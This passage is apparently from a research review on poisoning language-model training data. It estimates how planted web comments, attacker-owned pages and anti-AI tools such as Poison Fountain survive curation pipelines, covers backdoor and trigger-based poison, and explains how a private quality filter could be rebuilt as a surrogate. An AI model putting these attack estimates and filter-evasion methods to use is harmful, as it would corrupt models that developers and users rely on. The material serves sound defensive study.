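The difference affects estimates of how much effort an attack would take. Graf and colleagues start from the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. At a survival rate of 3.9 percent, about 6,300 posted comments would leave 250 in the corpus. But neither number is a reliable estimate of what that backdoor would require. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish,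 while a 37-word comment has about 50, so the 250 surviving comments would contain only 3 percent as much text.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. This comparison exaggerates the threat. To reach 0.13 percent, the attacker would have to comment on all 68 million pages that have comments in a crawl of two billion. About 2.7 million of those comments would survive, totaling roughly 100 million words, while the Wikipedia part of Dolma 3's pool has 3.7 billion tokens.

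Several things could make the true survival rate lower than 3.9 percent:

- The researchers put their comments into pages that Common Crawl had already saved. A real comment has to stay up until a crawler next visits, and a moderator or spam filter may remove it first. Graf and colleagues posted real comments only on private test sites, because live tests could have harmed other people's websites.
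- Many sites require an account. An appendix counts 84,429 pages with open forms among 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent. These totals are far larger than the sample in the main text, so the two don't match. If the same share held there, the overall estimate for an attacker without accounts would fall from 0.13 to 0.03 percent.
- The researchers tested deduplication of whole documents, but Dolma 3 also deletes long passages that occur more than once. A short comment is below the length that this step looks for, but the step also removes short stretches of text caught between two repeated passages, such as a site's standard header and footer.

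The 40.4 percent figure for the language filter probably overstates the filter's effect on planted comments. The sample came from the whole crawl, so many pages presumably failed because they were in another language, and someone who writes English comments would mostly post them on English pages. If all those English pages passed the language filter, the survival rate would be nearly 10 percent.

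The survival rate would differ in other pipelines. DCLM keeps only the top tenth of pages by quality score, whereas Dolma 3's filter kept 47.1 percent of the pages that reached it in this test. If pages with comments passed DCLM's filter at the average rate and everything else stayed the same, the survival rate would drop from 3.9 percent to about 0.8 percent. Large AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages at different intervals, and Graf and colleagues had only Common Crawl as a proxy for them.

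The estimate also counts each surviving page once, although developers may train on it several times. In an example for one topic, Ettinger and colleagues discard the bottom 40 percent of pages by quality and use the top 5 percent seven times. If 100 planted comments were spread evenly across the topic's quality range, 40 would be discarded, but the five on the best pages would appear a total of 35 times in training. Text planted on a very good page is therefore used in training far more often than the survival rate suggests.

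### Why advertisements fail

An attacker could pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of sites without each owner's approval, but the text has to be in the page that the crawler saves. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and identified no text advertisements. Of the slots, 92.9 percent were empty placeholders that a script would have filled once someone opened the page. Nearly all the others were fragments that the researchers could not classify, and 0.15 percent were image banners.

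Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so a crawler that does might have found more text from advertisers. To check, the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser and waited for the advertisements to appear. Most slots then filled, but 75.9 percent of them held a frame from another website. Browsers isolate such frames from the surrounding page, so the advertiser's words never become part of its text. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two thirds of those slots held topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advertisement, and the rest held bits of program code.

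P(captured) is therefore practically zero for these advertisements, which makes the whole product practically zero, however well they are written and however many sites carry them. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or other advertising that a publisher places in the page itself. The researchers excluded those because the publisher decides what appears, so it is hard to buy large numbers of them without anyone reading them.

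### Does revising a comment help?

Graf and colleagues also ran the most direct published test of whether someone can use public filters to write text that passes them. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, aims such as spreading a false scientific claim, defaming a public figure or misstating which company built a chatbot. For each aim, the model wrote a comment meant to pass the filters and still convey the message. The researchers put the comment on a saved page, ran the page through extraction and Dolma 3's filters, and gave the model the result to help it improve the next version.

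The share of comments that survived did not rise significantly over several rounds of feedback, even though the attacker had a capable writer, access to the real filters and as many private attempts as the researchers allowed.

The main reason is probably that a short comment barely changes the score of a long page. In the earlier invented example, the saw guide scored 0.63 with a 38-word comment whose words contributed −1 each. Rewriting the comment so that each word contributes +1 raises the score only to 0.65. Even a complete rewrite would change the decision only if the page was already very close to the threshold.

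A commenter has even less influence over the other filters. Site blocklists apply regardless of the comment, and rules about length, symbols and repetition depend mostly on the rest of the page. The language filter mainly measures the language of the article.

Thresholds can also be so low that the wording of a comment hardly matters. Graf and colleagues print one successful example, a comment claiming there is no gravity in Australia. Its page scored 0.003 (−5.8 in logits), and the threshold for the page's topic was 0.00001 (−11.5). If the page had 900 words besides a 38-word comment, each word of the comment would have to contribute about 140 less for the page to fail, which is implausible for any wording.

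In the test, the quality filter removed more than half of the pages that reached it, even though its threshold was only 0.00001. Dolma 3's classifier was trained to distinguish web pages from chatbot conversations and popular explanations, so it gives many ordinary web pages a score close to zero. Ettinger and colleagues rank pages within each topic and divide them by percentile, so a page with a tiny score can still rank above many others on the same topic.

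The experiment is also limited as evidence about tuning in general, for two reasons. First, GPT-4.1 was already trying to pass the filters in the first round, so the experiment measures how much feedback improved on that attempt, not how much it would help someone who had never thought about filters. Second, GPT-4.1 rewrote its comments after seeing results, whereas an attacker with the classifier's weights can calculate the effect of each word. That attacker would find better wording, but it would help little when the comment is short and the page is long.

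### Pages that belong to the attacker

If the Tarvel employee owns the page, they control all of its text, so P(injectable) is 1. Graf and colleagues did not test such pages, so their finding that revision doesn't help can't be applied to them. The closest evidence comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, who had a model rewrite whole pages in the style of Wikipedia without any feedback from the filters. The rewriting moved about 6 percent of the pages across a quality threshold.

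*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, provides some evidence that propagandists' own pages reach crawls. Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is trying to influence language models. Common Crawl's archive contained 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

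DFRLab did not run these pages through any filters, so their survival rate is unknown. Dolma 3 can contain very few of them in any case, because its crawls stop at the end of 2024. As a rough guide, about 1.2 percent of the web documents that Dolma 3's developers started with reached the final mix. At that rate, about 500 of 40,000 pages would survive. Fluent news articles might survive more often than the average page, but deduplication would remove many articles copied from other sites.

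DFRLab looked for older propaganda in the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. The researchers gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. It reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

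DFRLab concludes from the second result that pages in Common Crawl don't always end up in the training data. That is true, since Meta filters its data, but we can't tell from the test whether filters removed those pages. Models mostly memorize text that they see many times, so Llama could have trained on each page once and still be unable to recite it. We also can't tell how the RT article got into the training data, because other websites may have copied it.

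The audit also confirms the finding about scripts. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, uses scripts to load the text of its pages. Common Crawl had saved many of these pages, but the saved copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Paid press releases on the same sites, a kind of publisher-controlled advertising that HalfLife left out, didn't depend on scripts. Llama reproduced one nearly verbatim, but it may have learned it elsewhere, since press releases also appear on many other sites.

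### Poison that a program writes

A fluent comment can pass because nobody had to choose its words for their effect on the model's training. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tested text whose words were chosen for that effect. The method is meant to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone has trained a model on it. It teaches the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although the two never appear together in the training data.

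Bouaziz and colleagues first calculated the gradient for the secret prompt and response, meaning how training on them would change the model's parameters. A program then adjusted the tokens of a different text until its gradient pointed in nearly the same direction, so that training on this text would push the model towards the secret response. In models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the method worked when such texts made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens, and the models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

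The texts are a jumble of word fragments, names and stray punctuation. Bouaziz and colleagues ran them through a neural-network quality classifier that comes with NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, and it rated every one low quality. They acknowledge that developers could easily filter the texts out. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but their evidence for that is weaker. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the texts but no figure for ordinary pages, so it isn't clear where a developer would set the threshold.

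The test shows less than its perfect result suggests. The program chose tokens only for their effect on the model, not for readability. A program could optimize for both that effect and a high classifier score, but nobody knows how much of the effect would remain. The classifier also scored these texts alone, whereas Dolma 3's classifier scored each comment together with a full page of someone else's writing.

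### What the surviving text does to a model

Graf and colleagues trained a separate set of models to test whether comments that reach the corpus have any effect. They chose three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short questions and answers that favoured the first company in each pair. They mixed 40 of these per pair into training data from Dolma 3, repeating them until they made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter.

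To measure the effect, the researchers used 20 unseen questions and answers for each company pair. They compared the probability each model assigned to the answer as written with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the company names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the planted company 50 percent of the time, and clean models did so 51 to 57 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

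| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Before tuning, a 0.1 percent dose of poison shifted every model by about 20 points. Tuning left 40 percent of this shift in the smallest model, 4 percent in the 709-million-parameter model and 14 percent in the largest. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining shift was 2 to 4 points at all three doses, although the highest was a hundred times the lowest. Differences that small may be partly noise, given how few questions the researchers used.

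The results also suggest that, for a claim without a trigger, the number of planted documents may matter more than their share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01 percent poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001 percent trained on almost the same amount of planted text, 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, but the larger model saw about eleven times as much clean text. Before tuning, the smaller model shifted by 9.5 points and the larger by 11.1, so the extra clean text did not visibly dilute the poison. This looks more like the fixed number that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors than like a fixed percentage, though other pairs of runs match less closely and larger models may learn more from the same text.

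The format of the planted text made little difference before tuning. At 0.1 percent poison, chatbot conversations, text with question and answer labels, and text with no labels each shifted the models by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the unlabelled text had no measurable effect on the two largest models, with changes of +0.1 and −0.3 points. The unlabelled text looked most like something a person might write in a comment, and it would be the hardest for a filter to recognize.

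In these runs, ordinary tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift. This suggests that mild preferences in small models can be largely removed without training the model again from the beginning, which DFRLab calls the only fix once harmful text is in a model's weights. But Zhang and colleagues found that biased comparisons measurably survived chatbot training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their models had trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly twice as many as the most heavily poisoned model here, and their later training used different data. Either could explain why the results differ, and no one has tested a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

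For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the lowest dose of 0.001 percent is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If one comment in 25 survives, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 of them. In this experiment, that dose produced a shift of 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it.

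## Why can well-written false text pass without any tuning?

An attacker has reason to reword a page only if the filter would otherwise reject it, and many false pages would pass as written. Rules and classifiers use only the text, but whether a page is true also depends on the world. A true page and a false one can therefore get the same result from every filter.

Suppose the woodworking club's guide explains that rip saws cut along the grain and crosscut saws cut across it. Swapping the two names makes the sentence false, but the page still contains the same words. A fastText classifier therefore gives both versions the same score, or almost the same if it also uses word pairs.

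This would matter less if false pages were usually badly written. Many probably are, so a quality filter may make a corpus more accurate on average without checking a single fact. If "odds" means the number of false pages for every true one, then

odds after filtering = odds before × P(kept | false) / P(kept | true)

Suppose 100 pages in a pool of 1,000 are false, and a filter keeps 20 percent of the true pages but 10 percent of the false ones. That leaves 180 true pages and 10 false ones, so the false share falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. Someone who plants false pages can avoid this drop by writing them as well as the true ones. The filter then keeps 20 percent of both, and the false share stays at 10 percent.

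In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on text that other people had already put on the web. They followed the output of three tools, built by opponents of AI, through public curation pipelines.

### A service that writes errors on request

One of the tools, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates faulty code and text for AI crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported its launch in January 2026, although Zhang, Jiang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. Its makers say on their website that they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed member of the group told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major American AI companies.

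Participating site owners forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which generates a new response each time. In August 2026 the researchers collected 2,000 responses, 98 percent of them unique. They classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable.

Three annotators then checked a sample of 322 documents for false factual claims, broken logic, calls to nonexistent APIs and misuse of real ones. (An API is the set of commands a program uses to work with other software.) They found at least one defect in 219 documents, or 68.0 percent. The rate was 66.5 percent for code and 69.6 percent for text. More than half of the code documents misused a real API, and 41.8 percent of the texts stated a fabricated fact.

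Many of the errors are easy to miss. One news item describes a baseball game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. A passage of documentation mentions Python 3.20, a version that doesn't exist either. In one program, two branches are swapped, so it records a value as empty whenever there is one to record. The code is syntactically valid and every command in it is real.

The audit has two weaknesses as a measure of well-written false text. First, "broken logic", the most common defect in the texts, includes scrambled phrases such as "serves success, your not your comfort", which a careful reader would notice at once. Second, the annotators checked only Poison Fountain's output. Programmers make mistakes too, so an unknown share of ordinary code would have failed the same audit.

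Agreement among the annotators was very high, at 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers gave the same criteria to six language models, the best reached only 0.57 agreement with the human labels. Three of the models came close to the overall defect rate but flagged different documents.

### Code passes and documentation doesn't

The researchers ran the code through the curation pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming. This pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 percent of raw files from the code-sharing site GitHub and 95.3 percent of files from The Stack, a curated code corpus. With samples of this size, the 1.4-point gap between Poison Fountain and GitHub could be due to chance.

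The defective share of the audited code was 66.5 percent before the pipeline and 65.2 percent after it. By the formula above, the ratio of the two survival rates is about 0.94. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pipeline had no effect on that share.

Checking whether the code's imports and library names exist would not have helped much. Poison Fountain's programs were less likely than those in The Stack to import something the researchers' check could not find (3.0 percent compared with 10.0 percent). Among Python files that used the standard library, about the same share in both sets referred to a name that isn't in it (3.4 percent for Poison Fountain and 3.8 percent for The Stack).

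But StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, while Poison Fountain serves its output as web pages. The 93.6 percent figure therefore applies only if someone uploads the code to a public repository, which at least one tool already automates.

For text, the researchers rebuilt the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
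|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed FineWeb's and C4's pipelines more often than raw web pages did, but mainly because all three pipelines filter for English and only 28.1 percent of the raw pages were English. Among raw pages that passed language detection, 33.2 percent passed FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8 percent passed C4's. Compared with those pages, the planted text passed less often in one pipeline and slightly more often in the other.

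DCLM's pipeline removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text. When applied directly, DCLM's classifier scored 42.6 percent of these texts above its keep threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. But the pipeline applies heuristic filters first, and pages they remove never reach the classifier. One of these filters, a rule that DeepMind's researchers wrote for Gopher, accounted for 97.2 percent of all removals of Poison Fountain text. It requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter. Most of Poison Fountain's text is written as technical documentation, which is probably full of numbers, symbols and scraps of code that count as words without letters.

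The rule also rejects most accurate documentation. The DCLM pipeline kept 0.2 percent of 2,000 genuine documents of similar length from seven open-source software projects, and FineWeb's kept 0.3 percent. C4's pipeline, which does not include the rule, kept about half of both the genuine documentation and the poisoned text.

The DCLM pipeline is strict with any text. In this reconstruction it removed almost 99 percent of the pages from FineWeb, so the planted text's survival rate of 0.1 percent doesn't mean that the pipeline detects falsehood. A developer who noticed how much good documentation the letter rule was discarding might relax it. The planted text would then reach a classifier that scores it above the threshold almost four times as often as it does ordinary English pages.

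Poison Fountain's texts other than documentation seem to pass FineWeb's pipeline much more often. Of 50 texts that the researchers classified by genre, 41 were documentation and 7 were news. The pipeline kept 1.6 percent of the documentation but 13.0 percent of all the texts. If about 82 percent of all the texts are documentation, the other 18 percent must pass at a rate of roughly 65 percent to produce that average. This estimate is rough because it depends on a sample of 50, but it suggests that the news-like texts pass FineWeb's rules more often than the average English web page.

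The FineWeb pipeline did not keep correct texts at a higher rate either. Of the 158 audited texts, it kept 23 of the 110 with defects and 4 of the 48 without. These numbers are too small to show that it keeps defective text more often, but there is no sign that it removes texts because of their defects.

Poison Fountain's text also scored better than real web pages on two other common measures. A FineWeb-Edu classifier gave it an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for pages from FineWeb, although both averages are far below the 3 that FineWeb-Edu requires. The text was easier for a language model to predict, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42, so a filter that removes improbable text would be more likely to keep it than real web pages.

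Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026 and may have tested some of them on filters. If so, the developer missed a well-known rule that removes most of the generator's text. The code it generates passes almost as often as real code because it looks like real code.

### Nonsense in the right format

The other two tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its operator's time and bandwidth. The researchers' crawler ran out of pages on an ordinary test site after 395 requests. On a copy of Iocaine, each request turned up more than four new addresses on average, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped the crawl after 1,500 requests.

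Tarpit pages don't make believable false claims, because most of them make no sense. Nepenthes uses a Markov generator, which picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a sample text. A few words in a row look normal, but the sentences have no meaning. Iocaine's pages contain titles, links and strings of words, but no article.

| Tarpit text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
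| Nepenthes, trained on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

These rates are low for reasons other than the pages' lack of meaning. Iocaine fails in FineWeb's pipeline because the text extractor finds no main text on 1,999 of 2,000 pages. Nepenthes passes nearly all of the Gopher rules because its words come from real prose in normal proportions. A different filter stops most Nepenthes text in each pipeline: one of FineWeb's own rules, C4's rule on end-of-line punctuation, and DCLM's classifier.

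When applied directly to Iocaine's pages, DCLM's classifier scored 89.7 percent of them above its keep threshold. In the full pipeline, language detection and the heuristic filters removed them all before they reached the classifier. The fastText classifier that Seo and colleagues trained made the same kind of mistake as DCLM's.

A third tarpit, which a blogger built for a personal website, passed the filters much more often. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1 percent of its archived pages and C4's kept 63.6 percent. To find out why, the researchers copied its page format, filled it with text from a Markov model trained on Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, and changed one property of the format at a time. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9 percent of the pages in the original format, but 16.4 percent when the researchers removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, although this didn't change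 how much sense the text made.

The results depended on different details in each pipeline. When the researchers raised the number of links on each page from 5 to 60, the share of pages that passed C4's filters fell from 49.2 to 28.6 percent. FineWeb's result did not change, because its extractor discards lists of links as menus. C4's list of blocked words had already rejected about half of the pages, because Darwin's book discusses sexual selection.

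Developers could remove most of this nonsense with a perplexity filter, which the published pipelines in the study leave out. Up to 68 percent of the Nepenthes pages passed such a filter with their HTML intact, because the predictable HTML tags lowered the average perplexity. After the researchers stripped the HTML, only about 1 percent passed.

### What has reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

The researchers also looked for the tools' output in public archives. Reddit users had disclosed eight public addresses that appeared to serve it. Common Crawl's monthly crawls from January to June 2026 had stored 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. Ten of the Poison Fountain documents contained code, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 pipeline.

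This is a tiny amount in crawls of about two billion pages each. The tools' developers run all three sites, so the archive provides no evidence that other site owners have spread the text. The researchers found one independent Poison Fountain site, but Common Crawl had no record of it. They did not count two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Common Crawl holds another 4,353 distinct documents from those two sites.

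One tarpit page has made it into FineWeb, a released training corpus. At the time of the study, FineWeb included crawls up to June 2025, so of the three sites only the Nepenthes maze could appear in it. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one page from the maze. The page contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

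The survival rate also predicts one page. Common Crawl captured 34 maze pages in that crawl, and the rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0 percent of archived maze pages, so the expected number was 1.02. This is a useful check on the reconstruction, although a single page can't confirm a rate.

Nobody can count Poison Fountain's documents in the same way. Each defect the annotators confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 responses, so searching for a fabricated name finds only the page it came from. The phrases that recur are genuine, such as licence notices and real product names, and also appear on clean pages. A developer who found one poisoned document could not use it to find the others, and deduplication would remove very few of them.

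### Poison with a measured effect

Poison Fountain might have passed the filters only because its errors are too weak to affect a model. To rule this out, the researchers also tested three published attacks that do change models. One puts a rare trigger word into film reviews, another plants a backdoor in models that complete code, and the third uses a trigger to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. They also ran the clean original of every poisoned document through the same filters and pipelines.

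The survival rates of poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. The poisoned version sometimes survived more often, as in the chatbot attack, where the clean answers are brief refusals and the poisoned ones are longer and more fluent. The trigger word in the film reviews lowered the survival rate by 3.4 points when the researchers applied individual filters in sequence, but made no difference in the three full pipelines. A perplexity filter caused the entire drop.

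The paired design is good because the two versions differ in little besides the poison. But the difference would also be zero if a pipeline removed nearly all of both versions, which could happen with review examples only a sentence or two long. The attacks were also designed for smaller, specialised datasets, not for pretraining on web pages.

A medical study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, comes closer to the Tarvel employee's aim of spreading a false claim without a trigger. The team implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, an American government site about patient safety. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where members of the team work, identifies the dataset as the Pile, an early public corpus,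 and reports that a language model wrote the false text.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8 percent when false text made up 0.001 percent of the training data. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer who chose filters by benchmark score would have had no reason to reject one that let this text through. Checking the finished model's answers against a database of medical facts caught 91.9 percent of the harmful ones.

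The dose is the same as the lowest that Graf and colleagues used, and they too measured an effect before instruction tuning. But Alber and colleagues put their text directly into the dataset, so their experiment does not include a survival rate. Their results and those of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues make it plausible that fluent false text could both pass the filters and change a model, but nobody has yet shown both with the same text.

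### Would scattered errors matter?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, but it would probably have little effect. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all trained models to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas 250 documents from Poison Fountain would contain hundreds of unrelated mistakes. A model that trains on one baseball report placing the Astros in Fort Worth will also train on thousands that place them in Houston.

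In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

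When the errors were random, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 percent, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, the largest model gave the correct one 48.8 percent, so it had no preference either.

In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 5 points above an even split when the model could not learn which wrong answer went with which problem, and about 7 points below when it could. The study has one author and covers only small models, and one of its false rules lost out to the truth, so the pattern isn't a general law.

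If the pattern carries over to web text, the consistency of errors may matter more than their number. Poison Fountain's mistakes resemble the random errors, which training partly discounted even though half of all the solutions were wrong. The Tarvel employee's claim is more like the false rule, because every planted page repeats it. The medical misinformation, which the team aimed at chosen topics, may also resemble the false rule.

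Ordinary training data also contains many errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* describes errors and half-truths in a training corpus as inevitable, and argues that models would make false statements even if they were trained on error-free text. A few hundred more mistakes among billions of documents would be hard to detect in a model's behaviour. Poison Fountain is therefore a poor way to damage language models in general, at least at its present size, but the corpus's size and existing errors don't protect against someone who wants to spread one specific claim.

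Activists who plant false text have so far had their most visible success through search. Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that an AI search answer in June 2026 repeated a false story that Reddit users had helped spread. An AI search tool can pick up such a story from current web pages without anyone training a model on it.

The argument that true text will outweigh false text is weakest for specialised models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, an opinion piece, argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because AI companies filter and review their data. It argues that the systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed because they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer checks. The piece gives no measurements, but a narrower dataset may well contain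 fewer accurate pages on the subject of a planted claim.

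## Can a private filter be reconstructed?

The tests so far have all used public pipelines, but companies that sell chatbots mostly keep theirs private. The Tarvel employee can't score a draft against a private filter, but could try to build a surrogate classifier from whatever the developer discloses. The surrogate would only have to be accurate enough that the drafts it scores highly usually pass the real filter.

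### Learning a filter from its decisions

A developer who hides a filter's weights may still reveal some of its decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how many decisions an attacker must see to get past a linear classifier, a type that includes fastText and the spam filters of the time. Their attacker can submit any message and learn whether the filter blocks it, but never sees a score.

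The attacker first looks for two messages that differ in one word, where the filter blocks one and passes the other. Such a pair shows which way that word pushes the decision. To find one, the attacker changes a blocked message one word at a time into a message that passes. The versions just before and after the decision flips are the pair.

If each feature can take any value, the attacker can measure every weight as precisely as desired, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the classifier. Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, which makes the weights harder to measure. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. But the attacker doesn't need all the weights, because their method can use polynomially many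 queries to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

In tests on two spam filters, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. More than half of successful runs came within 17 percent of the fewest possible changes. The attacker never found a first pair in 16 percent of runs on one filter and 28 percent on the other.

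A training-data filter doesn't answer queries, and Lowd and Meek left open what an attacker could learn by passive observation. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives a partial answer. If the attacker has a large sample of texts and the filter's decision on each, they can run the developer's learning algorithm on that sample. Since the developer's rule fits those decisions perfectly, the algorithm should find a rule close to it. An attacker with such a sample can therefore efficiently relearn any filter that a developer can efficiently learn. In Vorobeychik and Li's tests on Enron emails, this worked for both types of classifier, though much better for one than the other.

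The proof assumes that every label is correct and that the sample comes from the same pool of text that the filter judges. An attacker who can't query the filter has to get such labels from something the developer has published.

### Comparing a released dataset with the crawl

If a developer releases a filtered dataset, outsiders can use it to label millions of pages. Common Crawl is public, so they can look up which archived pages are in the dataset and which are missing, then train a surrogate filter to tell them apart.

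The label "kept" is reliable because every page in the dataset passed the filter, but "missing" is much less reliable because a page can be missing without the quality classifier having rejected it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that three of DCLM's heuristic filters, each applied alone, left between 28 and 50 percent of the raw text. DCLM's finished dataset contains 2.1 percent of it, so most of the missing text never reached the quality classifier.

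Ettinger and colleagues left roughly 249.5 billion documents out of Dolma 3, and only 6.5 billion of these (2.6 percent) were still in the pool when the team selected by topic and quality. An outsider who assumed that the quality classifier had rejected every missing page would therefore be wrong about the cause for at least 97 percent of those pages.

How much this hurts the surrogate depends on why the other pages are missing.

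Random sampling after filtering does little to hinder reconstruction. Suppose the classifier passes 90 percent of one kind of page and 30 percent of another, and the developer then keeps a random third of the pages that pass. The dataset will contain 30 percent of all pages of the first kind and 10 percent of all pages of the second. The surrogate still ranks the two kinds in the right order, although it needs more examples to do so.

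Deduplication gives copies of the same text contradictory labels. If 40 sites carry the same press release and the developer keeps one copy, an outsider sees one "kept" label and 39 "missing" labels for a text that passed the filter. The outsider can largely correct this by counting a text as kept if any copy is in the dataset, though this is harder when the copies differ slightly.

Heuristic filters depend on the text itself, so the surrogate learns them along with the classifier. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, a rule about words without letters removed nearly all technical documentation before DCLM's classifier could score it. A surrogate trained on the pipeline's output would give documentation low scores, even though the classifier does not. Those scores would still be accurate enough for an attacker, whose page has to pass every step of the pipeline.

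The surrogate could also learn something that doesn't help the attacker. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to tell which of several filtered versions of Common Crawl a text came from. With C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, it was right 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb, it was right 87.4 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for two human researchers.

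Much of this accuracy came from layout. Accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4 percent when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar formatting. A classifier given only word frequencies reached 63.5 percent. DCLM's text is especially easy to recognise because its extractor often puts line breaks between sentences. A surrogate trained on released text and raw crawl text might therefore learn to recognise the extractor's formatting, and an attacker who copied that formatting would gain nothing.

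Releasing scores would reveal far more about the filter than releasing pages. For a fastText classifier that doesn't use word pairs, each score gives one equation whose unknowns are the contributions of the words on the page. With enough varied pages, an outsider could solve for every word's contribution.

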